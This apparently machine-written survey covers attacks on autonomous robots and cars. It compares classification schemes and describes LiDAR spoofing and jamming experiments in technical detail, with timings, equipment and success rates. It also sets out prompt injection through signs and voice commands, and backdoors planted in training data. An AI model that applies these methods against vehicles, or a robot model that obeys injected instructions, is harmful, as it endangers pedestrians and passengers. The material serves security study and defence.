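# Attacks on Autonomous Robots and Vehicles: Classification, Incidents and the Gap Between Research and Deployed Defences

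## How autonomous robots work and what an attack on one is

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and moves, without a person steering each movement. Examples include self-driving taxis, delivery drones, factory arms, humanoids and robot vacuums. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the robot do something its owner or user does not want, such as braking for nothing, flying to the wrong place, stopping work or passing on camera images of someone's home. The attacker may never touch the robot. The entry point, where the attacker first influences the machine, can be a sticker on a road sign or a stolen password for a cloud account.

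Most of these machines follow a scheme that roboticists call sense, plan, act. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes each step by its inputs and outputs. Sensing turns raw data into facts such as the location of an obstacle, planning turns those facts and a map into a path, and acting turns the path into motor commands. Self-driving cars have one of the most complex versions of this chain.

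### One decision in a self-driving car

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van, 30 metres ahead.

Several kinds of sensor register the cyclist at almost the same moment. Cameras record colour and shape, including the text on signs and the colour of traffic lights. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is half the echo time multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds. Radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and copes with rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the roles of the three sensors in roughly this way. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles also have microphones that pick up sirens (Waymo, 2026).

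Perception software, mostly neural networks, then turns the raw data into a list of objects. From a camera image it produces boxes, each with a label ("cyclist") and a confidence score; from LiDAR points it produces three-dimensional boxes. Sensor fusion combines information from the sensors into one estimate. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe two types of fusion in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on car perception. Early fusion merges the raw data before the software looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and another program matches them. This program projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the program treats both boxes as the same cyclist. With a threshold of 0.5, two boxes of equal size must share more than two-thirds of their area.

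The car also has to know where it is. A GNSS receiver (GNSS is the general name for satellite positioning, and GPS is one such system) gives an absolute position. An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, registers acceleration and rotation and carries the estimate forward between satellite fixes. Engineers usually join the two with a Kalman filter, whose core is a single correction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

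Here K is the weight the filter gives to the new measurement, and in the simplest case it lies between 0 and 1. Many cars refine the result against a detailed stored map.

Prediction software now projects the cyclist's path a few seconds ahead and finds that it crosses the car's lane. The planner chooses a trajectory, which here means braking and moving slightly left. The controller converts the trajectory into brake and steering commands and sends them to the vehicle hardware over the CAN bus, the car's internal network. The documentation for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, describes this arrangement module by module. Once the commands are sent, the loop starts again. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres every tenth of a second, so delay is itself a hazard. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) warns that even modest delays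 can destabilize the control loop, so an attacker can do damage by slowing data down without falsifying any of it.

Newer systems combine many of these stages into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast part that combines sensor data and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds close similarities in how Tesla and Wayve describe their systems. The newer systems still perceive, predict and plan, but not always in separate programs.

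When a robot's software is split into separate programs, middleware carries messages between them. The most common middleware in robotics is ROS 2, which usually runs over a protocol named DDS. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that each program contains one or more nodes, which publish messages on named topics that other nodes subscribe to. A perception node, for example, might publish a list of objects that the planner reads. The middleware matches publishers to subscribers by topic name and data type, so a hostile program on the network can publish under the right name unless the operator switches on authentication. ROS 1, the earlier version, was designed with little attention to this problem; *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) lists DDS's built-in security standard among the reasons for choosing DDS. Autoware, another open-source driving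 system, uses ROS 2, while Apollo and the driver-assistance program openpilot have their own messaging software, according to *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

Beyond the onboard computer, the system includes a mobile-data link, the servers that deliver map and software updates, and the app the passenger used to order the ride.

### How other robots differ

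A drone runs a similar chain under tighter deadlines, since a multirotor in trouble cannot just stop where it is. In the open-source autopilot PX4, an estimator computes the drone's attitude and position, a controller calculates the correction needed, and a mixer divides that correction among the motors. Most of PX4's IMU drivers sample 1,000 times a second and publish 250 times a second. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, gives 400 cycles a second as a typical rate for the innermost control loop. A false IMU reading therefore reaches the motors within milliseconds. Drones also depend heavily on radio. PX4's hardware list includes one radio link for telemetry to a ground station and another for manual control.

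A factory arm stays in one place and mostly repeats positions that an engineer taught it, often with a handheld pendant. It may need little perception, so the more obvious entry points are its controller, the pendant and the plant network. A humanoid has to balance and handle objects, and many recent designs also follow spoken or written requests. Some use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and instructions and outputs robot actions, so an instruction can itself be an entry point. A robot vacuum is too slow and light to do much harm by collision, but it has a map of someone's home, often a camera, and a cloud account that links both to a phone.

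### How one false input reaches the brakes

According to Khan and colleagues, the weak point of the chain is that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. The planner receives a list of objects with positions and speeds, and it cannot detect from that list that a cyclist on it does not exist. The modules work this way because repeating the whole analysis of the raw data at every stage would take too long in a moving car.

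Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses timed laser pulses to make a LiDAR report a vehicle that is not there. This ghost vehicle must appear very close to cause hard braking directly, but creating one nearer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detection software. An indirect attack is more feasible, in which the attacker places a moving ghost at medium range and sustains it over many scans. The tracking software registers a vehicle, the prediction software extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Every stage after the sensor works correctly, but on false data, and the car's own emergency braking endangers the passengers.

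This route works only if the ghost lasts long enough for the tracker to accept it and the LiDAR outweighs the camera in the fusion step. Researchers therefore distinguish model-level success, where a model's output is wrong, from system-level success, where the whole robot then behaves wrongly. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack can achieve model-level success without system-level success.

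Some cars also have a check near the end of the chain. Waymo runs a separate validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. This protection is probably partial, because the layer can catch a bad plan but would need independent evidence about the road to catch a false object. In Waymo's 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Open-source software has fewer safeguards. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists fail-safe functions, redundancy and state monitoring among the features that its designers postponed and have since added. According to Autoware's *Architecture design*, the component meant to check candidate trajectories does not yet run in release 2.0.0.

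A pure end-to-end system uses one network to turn pixels into steering, so it has fewer intermediate results to check. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such designs introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells the alternative.

### The basic kinds of attack

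An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output that the attacker chose or that favours the attacker. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers placed so that a classifier labels it as a different sign. In the simplest case, the attacker solves an optimization problem: given an image x and a model f, find the smallest change d for which f(x + d) equals the wrong label the attacker wants.

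The attacker's method depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as one made with full knowledge of the system. For example, someone who downloads an open-source driving model can compute exactly how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the results, as a person might by putting different objects in front of a robot vacuum and noting which ones it steers around. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Making that many queries is easy when the model is on a web server but harder when each one requires driving a car past a sign.

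A transfer attack avoids most of those queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a model they have, then uses it on one they cannot inspect. For example, an attacker could design a poster to defeat a free pedestrian detector, then hold it up in front of a commercial car. Transfer attacks sometimes work because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

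Spoofing and jamming interfere with signals, so they can work against robots that use no machine learning. Spoofing means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, such as forged satellite signals that shift a drone's computed position. The Kalman correction above shows why repeated false signals have more effect than a single one. If K is 0.2, one satellite fix that is 10 metres wrong moves the estimate by 2 metres, and five such fixes in a row move it by about 6.7 metres, provided that no other sensor or plausibility check intervenes. Jamming drowns the real signal in noise, so the drone loses its satellite position altogether. A jammed receiver often detects the loss, and the robot can then fall back on other sensors or land, but successful spoofing gives the robot no such warning.

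Sensor fusion makes both harder, because a false signal in one sensor may conflict with the others. If the LiDAR data show a van where the camera shows empty road, the software has a disagreement to resolve. Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can also target the rule it uses to resolve such disagreements.

### Safety and security

Safety engineering deals with accidents and faults, such as a worn cable or a worker who steps too close, while security deals with deliberate attacks. The 2021 article *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* describes safety as protecting the environment from the robot, and security as protecting the robot from its environment.

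If a camera misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases, and a LiDAR does too for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million cases, which may satisfy a safety assessor. But that figure assumes the failures are independent, so it doesn't apply when an attacker designs an object to defeat both sensors at once.

Certification has the same gap. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, does not cover intentional abuse, according to a technical report on IT attacks against machines (ISO, 2018). An assessor can therefore find every guard and emergency stop in order without checking who can log in to the controller. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* points out that a car's code can likewise comply with MISRA, a coding standard for safety-critical systems, and still send messages over a channel without encryption or authentication, so that an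 outsider can read or alter them.

Standards bodies have begun to close the gap for factory robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which replaced the 2011 edition, adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where they affect the robot's safety, according to ANSI, the American standards body. The requirements therefore seem not to cover an attacker who steals production data from a robot arm without disturbing its motion. The standard also excludes service robots and household products, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

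### Vulnerabilities, demonstrations and incidents

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Many software vulnerabilities have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue. A LiDAR that accepts any well-timed pulse of the right wavelength has a vulnerability too, although no programmer made a mistake. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on equipment they own or have permission to test. An incident is an attack on an owner, operator or passenger who did not consent.

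Demonstrations show what is possible under test conditions, but they are a poor guide to what criminals do, as two cases from outside robotics in NIST's report suggest. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or other people's photographs. In the second case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring, and used none of the optimization common in the research literature.

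The older evidence on robot incidents is limited. *Robot Cybersecurity, a review* reports a 2019 survey of ROS users in which 9% of 52 respondents had witnessed a cyberattack. The figure was 27% among PX4 users in 2020, but that was three of 11 people, and the question covered "security issues", which could include a flaw nobody had exploited.

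## How attacks on robots have been classified

Since 2017, researchers have proposed at least ten ways of classifying attacks on robots, and none has become standard. The schemes differ partly because they were written for different readers. A company that tests a robot before sale needs a list of things to inspect, while someone comparing research papers needs to know which attacks work in similar ways. A sticker on a stop sign can therefore count as a physical or a digital attack, depending on the scheme, and one scheme has no category for it.

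### Schemes for testers and owners

Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, most of them at the Spanish robot-security company Alias Robotics, wrote *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018) for testers. The framework divides a robot into four layers: physical, network, firmware and application. The layers contain 14 "aspects" with 34 checks between them, and each check has an objective, a reason and a method. In the physical layer, for instance, the tester opens every door that has no lock and looks for communication ports behind it. In the application layer, the tester enters wrong passwords until the robot locks the account, which should generally happen within five attempts.

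The framework builds on a 2017 proposal by Shyvakov, which had four levels: physical, network, operating system and application. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues widened the operating-system level to "firmware" to include middleware. Shyvakov assumed that ordinary users would not normally connect to the robot's internal network, which links its sensors, motors and computers. The 2018 framework instead requires the same protection for internal networks as for external ones, because on some industrial arms anyone who reached the internal network could command the robot.

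None of the 34 checks covers what the robot's perception models recognize, so a self-driving car could pass them all and still miss a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The omission is understandable in a framework that treats a robot as a network of computers, but it leaves out most of the attacks that later surveys cover.

In ordinary computer security, testers can choose which attacks to try from public catalogues such as CAPEC, a list of common attack patterns. Hussain, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Tree to Model Checker*, propose a way to apply CAPEC to robots automatically. They write each pattern as a logical rule, in which a certain effect follows if the attacker has certain prerequisites. Software then fills in the rule with the parts of a particular robot and checks whether the effect can occur, with and without a countermeasure. Their paper is a research preview,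 so it is too early to judge how well this works. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) finds that no single catalogue adequately covers a robot that plans with a language model. It instead uses three categories: conventional attacks on computers and networks, adversarial attacks on perception, and conversational attacks through the language model.

*Cybersecurity of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Rodríguez Lera, Fernández Llamas and colleagues, 2017) classifies risks by who bears them. A household faces financial loss, injury and psychological harm, such as the spread of private information. A business could also lose its reputation and trade secrets. The paper also rates sensors from 1 to 5 by how much they threaten privacy if someone hacks the robot. Wheel encoders, which only register that the robot is moving, score 1, while microphones score 3 and cameras 4. The combined data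 from all the sensors score 5, because together they can reveal everything that happens in a room. For the owner of a robot vacuum, this rating is probably more useful than a list of ports, though it doesn't explain how an attacker would get the data.

*RoboJailBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots controlled by AI models, also classifies attacks by their consequences. Its 18 categories draw on Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, two industrial safety standards and accident reports. The categories include excessive force or pressure and unauthorized image capture. They help a tester check that a benchmark covers every type of harm, but are less useful for finding the cause, since a robot arm may press too hard because of a spoken command, a false force reading or a stolen password.

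### Schemes built on the robot's parts

Neupane and colleagues organized their 2023 survey around attack surfaces, ethical and legal concerns, and the security of human-robot interaction. Strictly speaking, only the attack surfaces are a classification of attacks. The ethical part includes questions that involve no attacker, such as whom a self-driving car should hit when a crash is unavoidable.

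The survey classifies attacks as physical if they target the sensors and digital if they target navigation, planning, control or the AI models. It puts malware, ransomware, backdoors and attacks on communication networks in a separate group. The boundary between physical and digital is hard to maintain. The survey lists a memory error in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, among the physical attacks because the library handles sensor data. It lists GPS spoofing twice, as an attack on the sensors and as an attack on navigation.

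Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, classifies accidents and attacks together. A cyber-physical system is any machine in which software controls a physical process, so the term covers power plants and insulin pumps as well as robots. Every disturbance gets three labels:

- Its origin is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic". The last term means that the software's model of the machine no longer matches the machine, as when a drone carries a heavier load with control settings meant for a lighter one.
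- Its layer is the place where it first becomes visible or actionable: the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network.
- Its effect is a corrupted value, disturbed timing or a mismatch between model and machine.

GPS spoofing and delaying network messages are both classified as adversarial. Spoofing acts at the sensor layer and corrupts a value, while delaying messages acts at the network layer and disturbs timing.

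The standard equations of control engineering make some of these differences precise. In the simplest, linear case they are:

next state = A × state + B × command + disturbance

measurement = C × state + noise

Here A describes how the machine moves by itself, B how commands change that movement, and C what the sensors measure. Spoofing a sensor adds a false term to the measurement, and injecting messages into a car's internal network adds one to the command. Secretly hanging a weight on a drone changes A itself. The controller may then make the drone unstable even though every reading and command is genuine, and a monitor that checks individual values may not detect the problem until the drone is almost out of control.

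The main advantage of this scheme is that it groups similar problems together. A worn gyroscope and one that an attacker disturbs with sound both give the controller false values, and the same recovery method might work for both. However, the scheme has no separate layer for perception models, and it describes effects as changes inside the control loop, such as "corrupted value", without recording whether the car braked or drove on. Attacks with several parts are also hard to classify. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges while it replayed 21 seconds of normal readings to the operators. Bulusu records it as acting on sensors and actuators at once, although actuators are not among the six layers.

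### Two surveys of attacks on driving

Most published research on fooling a robot's perception concerns cars, and two surveys have tried to put it in order.

In *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) included only attacks that address two gaps. The first is between what an attacker can do in the street, such as putting up a sticker, and the change in pixels that will mislead a model. The second is between the model's error (model-level success) and a wrong movement by the car (system-level success). They call research that addresses both gaps "semantic AI security". They found 53 such papers, mostly from leading venues between 2017 and 2021, and 48 of them presented new attacks.

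One classification sorts attacks by the component targeted, the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the attack vector, or route into the system. Of the attacks it covers, 63.0% involved changing something in the surroundings, 27.8% involved interfering with a sensor, and 11.1% required access to the software or the training process. (The groups overlap slightly.) Half of all the attacks changed the surface appearance of an object, a category labelled "object texture".

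The goals come from ordinary computer security, which distinguishes integrity, confidentiality and availability. If an attacker makes a robotaxi detect an obstacle that isn't there and it stops in the road for an hour, Shen and colleagues classify this as a violation of integrity because the detector's output was wrong, although a passenger might consider the taxi unavailable. Their definition of availability attacks covers only those that make outputs late or missing, and none of the papers described such an attack.

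Khan and colleagues, who described the two types of sensor fusion, published the more detailed survey in April 2026. They found 124 candidate papers by searching academic databases and following citations in both directions. They then removed papers that were off topic or from outside 2019 to 2025, read the rest in full and kept 48. They left out drones and other robots because these often use different and sometimes simpler sensor systems, so the survey's counts apply only to research on road vehicles.

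They coded each paper along seven dimensions:

- the type of perception attacked: camera, LiDAR, radar or several sensors fused together
- the stage at which the attacker interferes
- the goal: a wrong label, a missed or imaginary object, or a misread lane
- the attacker's knowledge: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge) or black-box
- the attack surface: objects in the surroundings or the sensor itself
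- the test environment: simulation, recorded datasets or real-world tests
- whether the authors propose sensor fusion as a defence

Of the survey's 48 papers, 41 describe input-level attacks, which alter the sensor data, for example with stickers or false laser echoes. Seven describe processing-level attacks on the algorithms, such as slowing down the tracking software or tampering with training data. Six describe fusion-level attacks, which exploit how the car combines data from its sensors. The numbers add up to 54 because some papers count at more than one level.

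Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected fusion, which is supposed to make the car robust. That seems right, but the dominance of input-level attacks is partly to be expected, because someone at the roadside can reach a car's sensors and usually nothing else. Even an attack aimed at fusion often has to begin with a sensor. The dimensions for test environment and defence show other gaps. Most of the attacks were tested only on datasets or in simulators, and authors often recommended fusion without testing it.

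The survey separately describes how the attacks work. It distinguishes three media: printed patches and similar surface patterns, three-dimensional objects, and devices that send false signals. It identifies 20 attack methods across these media, and one paper can contribute several. Two methods count as different if they use different media, target different parts of the perception software or rely on different physical principles. Sticking a pattern on a stop sign and projecting an image onto it are therefore separate methods, because the medium differs. A laser and electromagnetic interference can both put false points into a LiDAR's data, but they are separate methods because they rely on different physical principles.

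The 20 methods are not presented as a complete list, and the number would change with finer or coarser distinctions. The coding is also inconsistent in places. The text uses stickers on signs as its example of method 1, but the table of methods lists a paper on stop-sign stickers under method 4. The same paper is classed as misclassification (the car misreads the sign) in one table and as a hiding attack (the car doesn't detect the sign) in the other. The counts by stage are probably more reliable than the classification of any single paper.

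### Classing an attack by where it enters

The newest of these schemes covers robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models and VLAs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. They object to the usual practice of grouping attacks by method. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as information. The instructions may come from a screen in the room, a document the robot retrieves or another robot, and a defender cannot tell from the method's name which of these to guard.

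Their solution is to class an attack by the first trust boundary it breaks. In plain terms, this is the earliest point at which the attacker can make something the robot relies on untrustworthy. They define twelve such points and group them into five layers:

- development and supply chain: training data, models and components from other companies
- incoming information: user instructions, stored context and memory, the meaning of signs and screens in the surroundings, sensor data, and the robot's record of the world and its own position
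- decisions: internal reasoning, task planning, and the code or action commands the model produces
- infrastructure: middleware, networks and cloud services, and communication between robots
- physical execution: direct control of movement, stopping and availability

A complete description of an attack includes the first boundary broken, the method, the path through the rest of the system and the final effect. Suppose someone uses a warehouse robot's normal voice interface to persuade it to drive into a shelf. The instruction corrupts the plan, the plan produces a bad motor command, and the robot moves wrongly. Liu and colleagues class this as an attack through user instructions and record everything that follows the instruction as the attack's path and effect. They would class it as an attack on physical execution only if the attacker had directly manipulated the trajectory, the motor commands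 or the stop function.

Without this rule, almost every successful attack would belong to two or more classes. Most successful attacks end in a wrong movement, so the "physical execution" class would include attacks that use voice commands, stickers, forged satellite signals or stolen passwords, and a total across the classes would count each of these twice. The rule also keeps a record of the cause. A company that knew only that its robots had driven into shelves would not know whether to repair the voice interface or the position sensors.

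Backdoor attacks need some care to classify. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the model misbehaves when a trigger later appears. The trigger may be a traffic cone beside the road, but Liu and colleagues still classify this as a supply-chain attack because the attacker got in during training.

The paper assigns each attack one primary entry point, but its coverage table counts every point involved in an attack. The 58 attack records therefore carry 149 labels in that table, an average of about 2.6 each. Sensor data and action commands each appear in 29 records, but many of the attacks counted under action commands entered elsewhere and passed through the commands on their way to the motors. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers on a subject measures academic attention, not risk.

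### One stop sign under six schemes

Suppose someone puts stickers with an adversarial pattern on a stop sign. A self-driving car's camera software fails to recognize the sign, so the car drives through the junction without stopping.

| Scheme | How it classes the attack |
|---|---|
| Mayoral Vilches and colleagues | No matching check |
| Neupane and colleagues | Physical in the discussion of stickers, but evading an AI model is a digital attack |
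| Shen and colleagues | Object texture, against camera object detection, to cause a traffic-rule violation |
| Bulusu | Adversarial, sensor layer, corrupted value |
| Khan and colleagues | Input-level, printed patch, against sign recognition |
| Liu and colleagues | Entry through perception and sensors |

Bulusu and Liu et al. both classify the sticker attack as an attack on the sensors. However, the camera records the stickers accurately and the error occurs in the model that interprets the image, so a better camera would not necessarily help.

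Shen and colleagues class attacks on stop signs as traffic-rule violations because that is what the attackers aim for. Some of the papers in this class measured only how often the detector missed the sign, and a car can still stop even if its detector misses the sign in many video frames. The goal listed in the table is therefore not evidence that any car failed to stop.

Suppose the sign carries plain words instead of stickers, and a car with a vision-language model reads them as an instruction to drive on. Shen and colleagues would presumably still class this as object texture, since the attacker has again changed the surface of a sign. Liu and colleagues would put it in another class, the meaning of signs and screens in the surroundings. The model reads the words correctly but wrongly lets them override the passenger's instructions and the traffic rules. The car needs a rule about which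 sources may give it orders, because training the model to resist adversarial patterns would not fix this error.

These two classes are less distinct than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe a printed patch as corrupting the raw observation, but the camera captures printed patterns and printed words in the same normal way. The clearer difference is that the model misreads the pattern, whereas it reads the words correctly but gives them too much authority.

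A third variant would look the same as the first two to a witness at the junction, but its stickers have no special pattern. Instead, someone has tampered with the training data so that the model fails to recognise any stop sign with a yellow square on it. The schemes mostly agree on how to classify this attack. Khan and colleagues have a class for data poisoning, Shen and colleagues have one for backdoors, and Liu and colleagues place the attack in the supply chain.

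### The scheme used from here on

The following sections describe each attack by its entry point, what it corrupts and its physical effect. This report uses Liu and colleagues' rule to identify the entry point. What the attack corrupts is the first thing it makes wrong, such as a sensor signal, a model's output, an instruction, a program or a record of who may log in. The physical effect is what the robot then does.

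With the stickers, the entry point is the road sign, the attack corrupts the sign detector's output, and the car fails to stop. If a drone's GNSS receiver accepts forged signals, they corrupt the drone's position estimate and it flies to the wrong place. Some attacks have no physical effect. For example, an attacker with a stolen password may watch a home through a robot vacuum's camera while the vacuum cleans normally.

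"Effect" has other meanings in the literature. Bulusu uses it for a change in a signal, its timing or the model's fit. *Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) uses it for how well an attack or a defence works, how hard an attack is to notice and the side effects of a defence.

The remaining item is the evidence, which has four levels:

1. Dataset or simulation. Researchers run the attack on recorded sensor data or in a virtual world.
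2. Laboratory hardware. They use a real sensor or robot that they control, such as a research car with open-source driving software.
3. Commercial product tested by researchers. The target is a product on sale or in service, and the researchers usually cannot inspect all its software. In a 2020 case that Neupane and colleagues recount, researchers altered a speed-limit sign and made Tesla cars speed up by 50 miles per hour.
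4. Use against an unwilling target.

The first three levels are demonstrations, and the fourth is an incident. Existing schemes do not separate all four. Khan and colleagues distinguish simulations, datasets and real-world tests. Liu and colleagues recommend testing first in a simulator, then under realistic sensor conditions and finally on a real robot. Both schemes could group a student's test robot with a robotaxi in paid service, and neither has a category for crimes.

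The levels do not measure severity, and an attack need not pass through them in order. An attack that uses a stolen password can reach level 4 even if no one has published a paper on the method. An elaborate attack on sensor fusion may stay at level 1 for years. A level 3 result applies to the product and software version that the researchers tested. It may also be only a model-level success, for instance if a car displays the wrong speed limit but does not change its speed.

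## False signals sent to sensors

LiDARs, radars and satellite receivers measure signals that arrive from outside the robot, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter can add signals of their own. This requires no password and often no knowledge of the robot's software. The difficulties are mostly physical, such as matching the wavelength, sending enough power and keeping a narrow beam on a moving target.

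### How a false pulse adds or removes a point

A LiDAR computes distance from half the time an echo takes to return, so it records an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds as a point 15 metres away. A basic LiDAR cannot check whether the light came from its own laser. If a stronger pulse of the right wavelength arrives 50 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR records a point at 7.5 metres instead.

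The earliest attacks replayed the LiDAR's own pulses, which made real objects appear nearer or farther away, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). But a replayed pulse cannot create an object nearer than the attacker. If the attacker stands 30 metres away and wants a false car to appear at 10 metres, the false pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, but light takes 100 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres. The attacker must therefore fire 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does, which is possible only if they can predict its next pulse.

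An attacker can also use false pulses to hide a real object. One method makes the object's points appear so close to the sensor that most LiDAR models discard them as unreliable. This method also requires exact prediction. Another method scatters the points at random distances, so the software can no longer find the shape of a car or person.

### Tests on nine commercial LiDARs

Until recently, researchers had tested nearly all of these attacks on a single LiDAR, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better optics and electronics than earlier attackers, they could place more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's data in a pattern of their choice. A car just ahead produces about 2,000 points, so they could draw a whole car. Earlier attackers could place only about 200 points this way, so they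 had to look for small patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detection model.

However, the VLP-16 was the only model on which they could choose the pattern of false points. A later Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse creates two points at the same distance. Newer LiDARs vary the time between pulses (timing randomization) or mark their pulses to recognize their own echoes (pulse fingerprinting). Manufacturers introduced both features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also disrupt spoofing, because a timing error of 10 nanoseconds misplaces a point by 1.5 metres.

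Sato and colleagues then simulated how these errors would affect software that detects cars. Timing randomization cut the average success rate of fake-car attacks to between 16% and 34% for five detectors trained on the same dataset. One of these designs, trained on a different dataset, still detected the fake car every time. It reported a car even when only 10 of the fake car's points remained, so a sensitive detector can undo much of the sensor's protection.

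To hide objects from newer LiDARs, the team developed an attack that needs no prediction. The attacker fires pulses faster than the LiDAR does, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement and moves the real point to a random distance. In an outdoor test, this hid five real cars from Apollo's detection model for more than 10 seconds. The literature usually calls this attack spoofing, although it is closer to jamming. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, from which software cannot recover the original scene using the points alone.

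Pulse fingerprinting reduced the average success of hiding a car by 63%, but it reduced the average success of adding a fake car by only 3%. The fingerprinted LiDAR still let through about 100 false points at random, which is often enough for a detector to report a car. Removing 100 points from a real car, however, usually leaves enough for the detector to find it.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

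In the nine-LiDAR study, the LiDAR stood still, at most 10 metres from the attacker. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a LiDAR on a moving car, as described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They could not find the LiDAR with an ordinary camera even at 10 metres, so they used an infrared camera to locate it by its own laser light. Because an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres at 100 metres, a motor turned the spoofing device to follow the car, and two lasers with large lenses produced a beam wide enough to tolerate small errors. The device cost $2,300, plus roughly $10,000 of laboratory equipment.

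The researchers placed the device 2 metres from the lane on a private road. A pedestrian stood 10 metres in front of the device, also 2 metres from the lane. The car approached from 100 metres beyond the pedestrian, so the device had to aim from up to 110 metres away. The LiDAR was a Livox Horizon, which has timing randomization but no fingerprinting, and the detection software came from its manufacturer. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian.

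A car at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) takes 4.8 seconds to cover the 80 metres from 100 to 20 metres away. The team measured success only over the last 50 of those metres, or 3 seconds, because the car was still accelerating before that. They chose 20 metres because it is the braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. If the software takes half a second to react, the car needs about 28 metres to stop. A car that relied on this LiDAR alone would therefore detect a pedestrian in its lane too late.

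The results between 20 and 40 metres are the most convincing, because the detector found the pedestrian every time at those distances when there was no attack. At 60 to 70 metres it missed the pedestrian about a quarter of the time even without an attack, so the attack's 100% success rate there is partly due to the detector's weakness.

This attack required no knowledge of when the LiDAR would scan the pedestrian. Fingerprinted models were harder to fool. They appear to send two pulses for each measurement, with a varying gap between them, and to accept only echoes with the right gap. The check has to allow a small timing error. If an attacker sends pulses fast enough, some of them will fit the expected gap by chance:

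chance of a match ≈ allowed timing error ÷ time between attack pulses

Once the attack pulses are closer together than the allowed error, one of them always falls within it. But rapid firing overheats the laser and weakens its pulses. Sato and colleagues solved this by firing rapidly only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, so that the laser could cool for the rest of each scan. They had to know roughly when the scan would reach the object, which they estimated by detecting the LiDAR's own pulses, but they did not have to predict each pulse.

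In stationary tests, this attack removed at least 96% of the points in the target area on two fingerprinted LiDARs. On the road at 60 km/h, it always succeeded against a fingerprinted Hesai AT128 beyond 40 metres, but only 87% of the time at 30 to 40 metres and 50% at 20 to 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, so the attack may have had no effect there. The figure of 96% down to the braking distance therefore does not apply to fingerprinted LiDARs. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) described a prototype chip that also varies the strength of its pulses. The chip protected 73% of the points under attack.

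No self-driving software controlled the car in the 60 km/h tests. For a system-level test, Sato and colleagues used a small research vehicle with an older LiDAR and Autoware. It stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at up to 5 km/h under attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a ghost wall and stayed still while the attack lasted.

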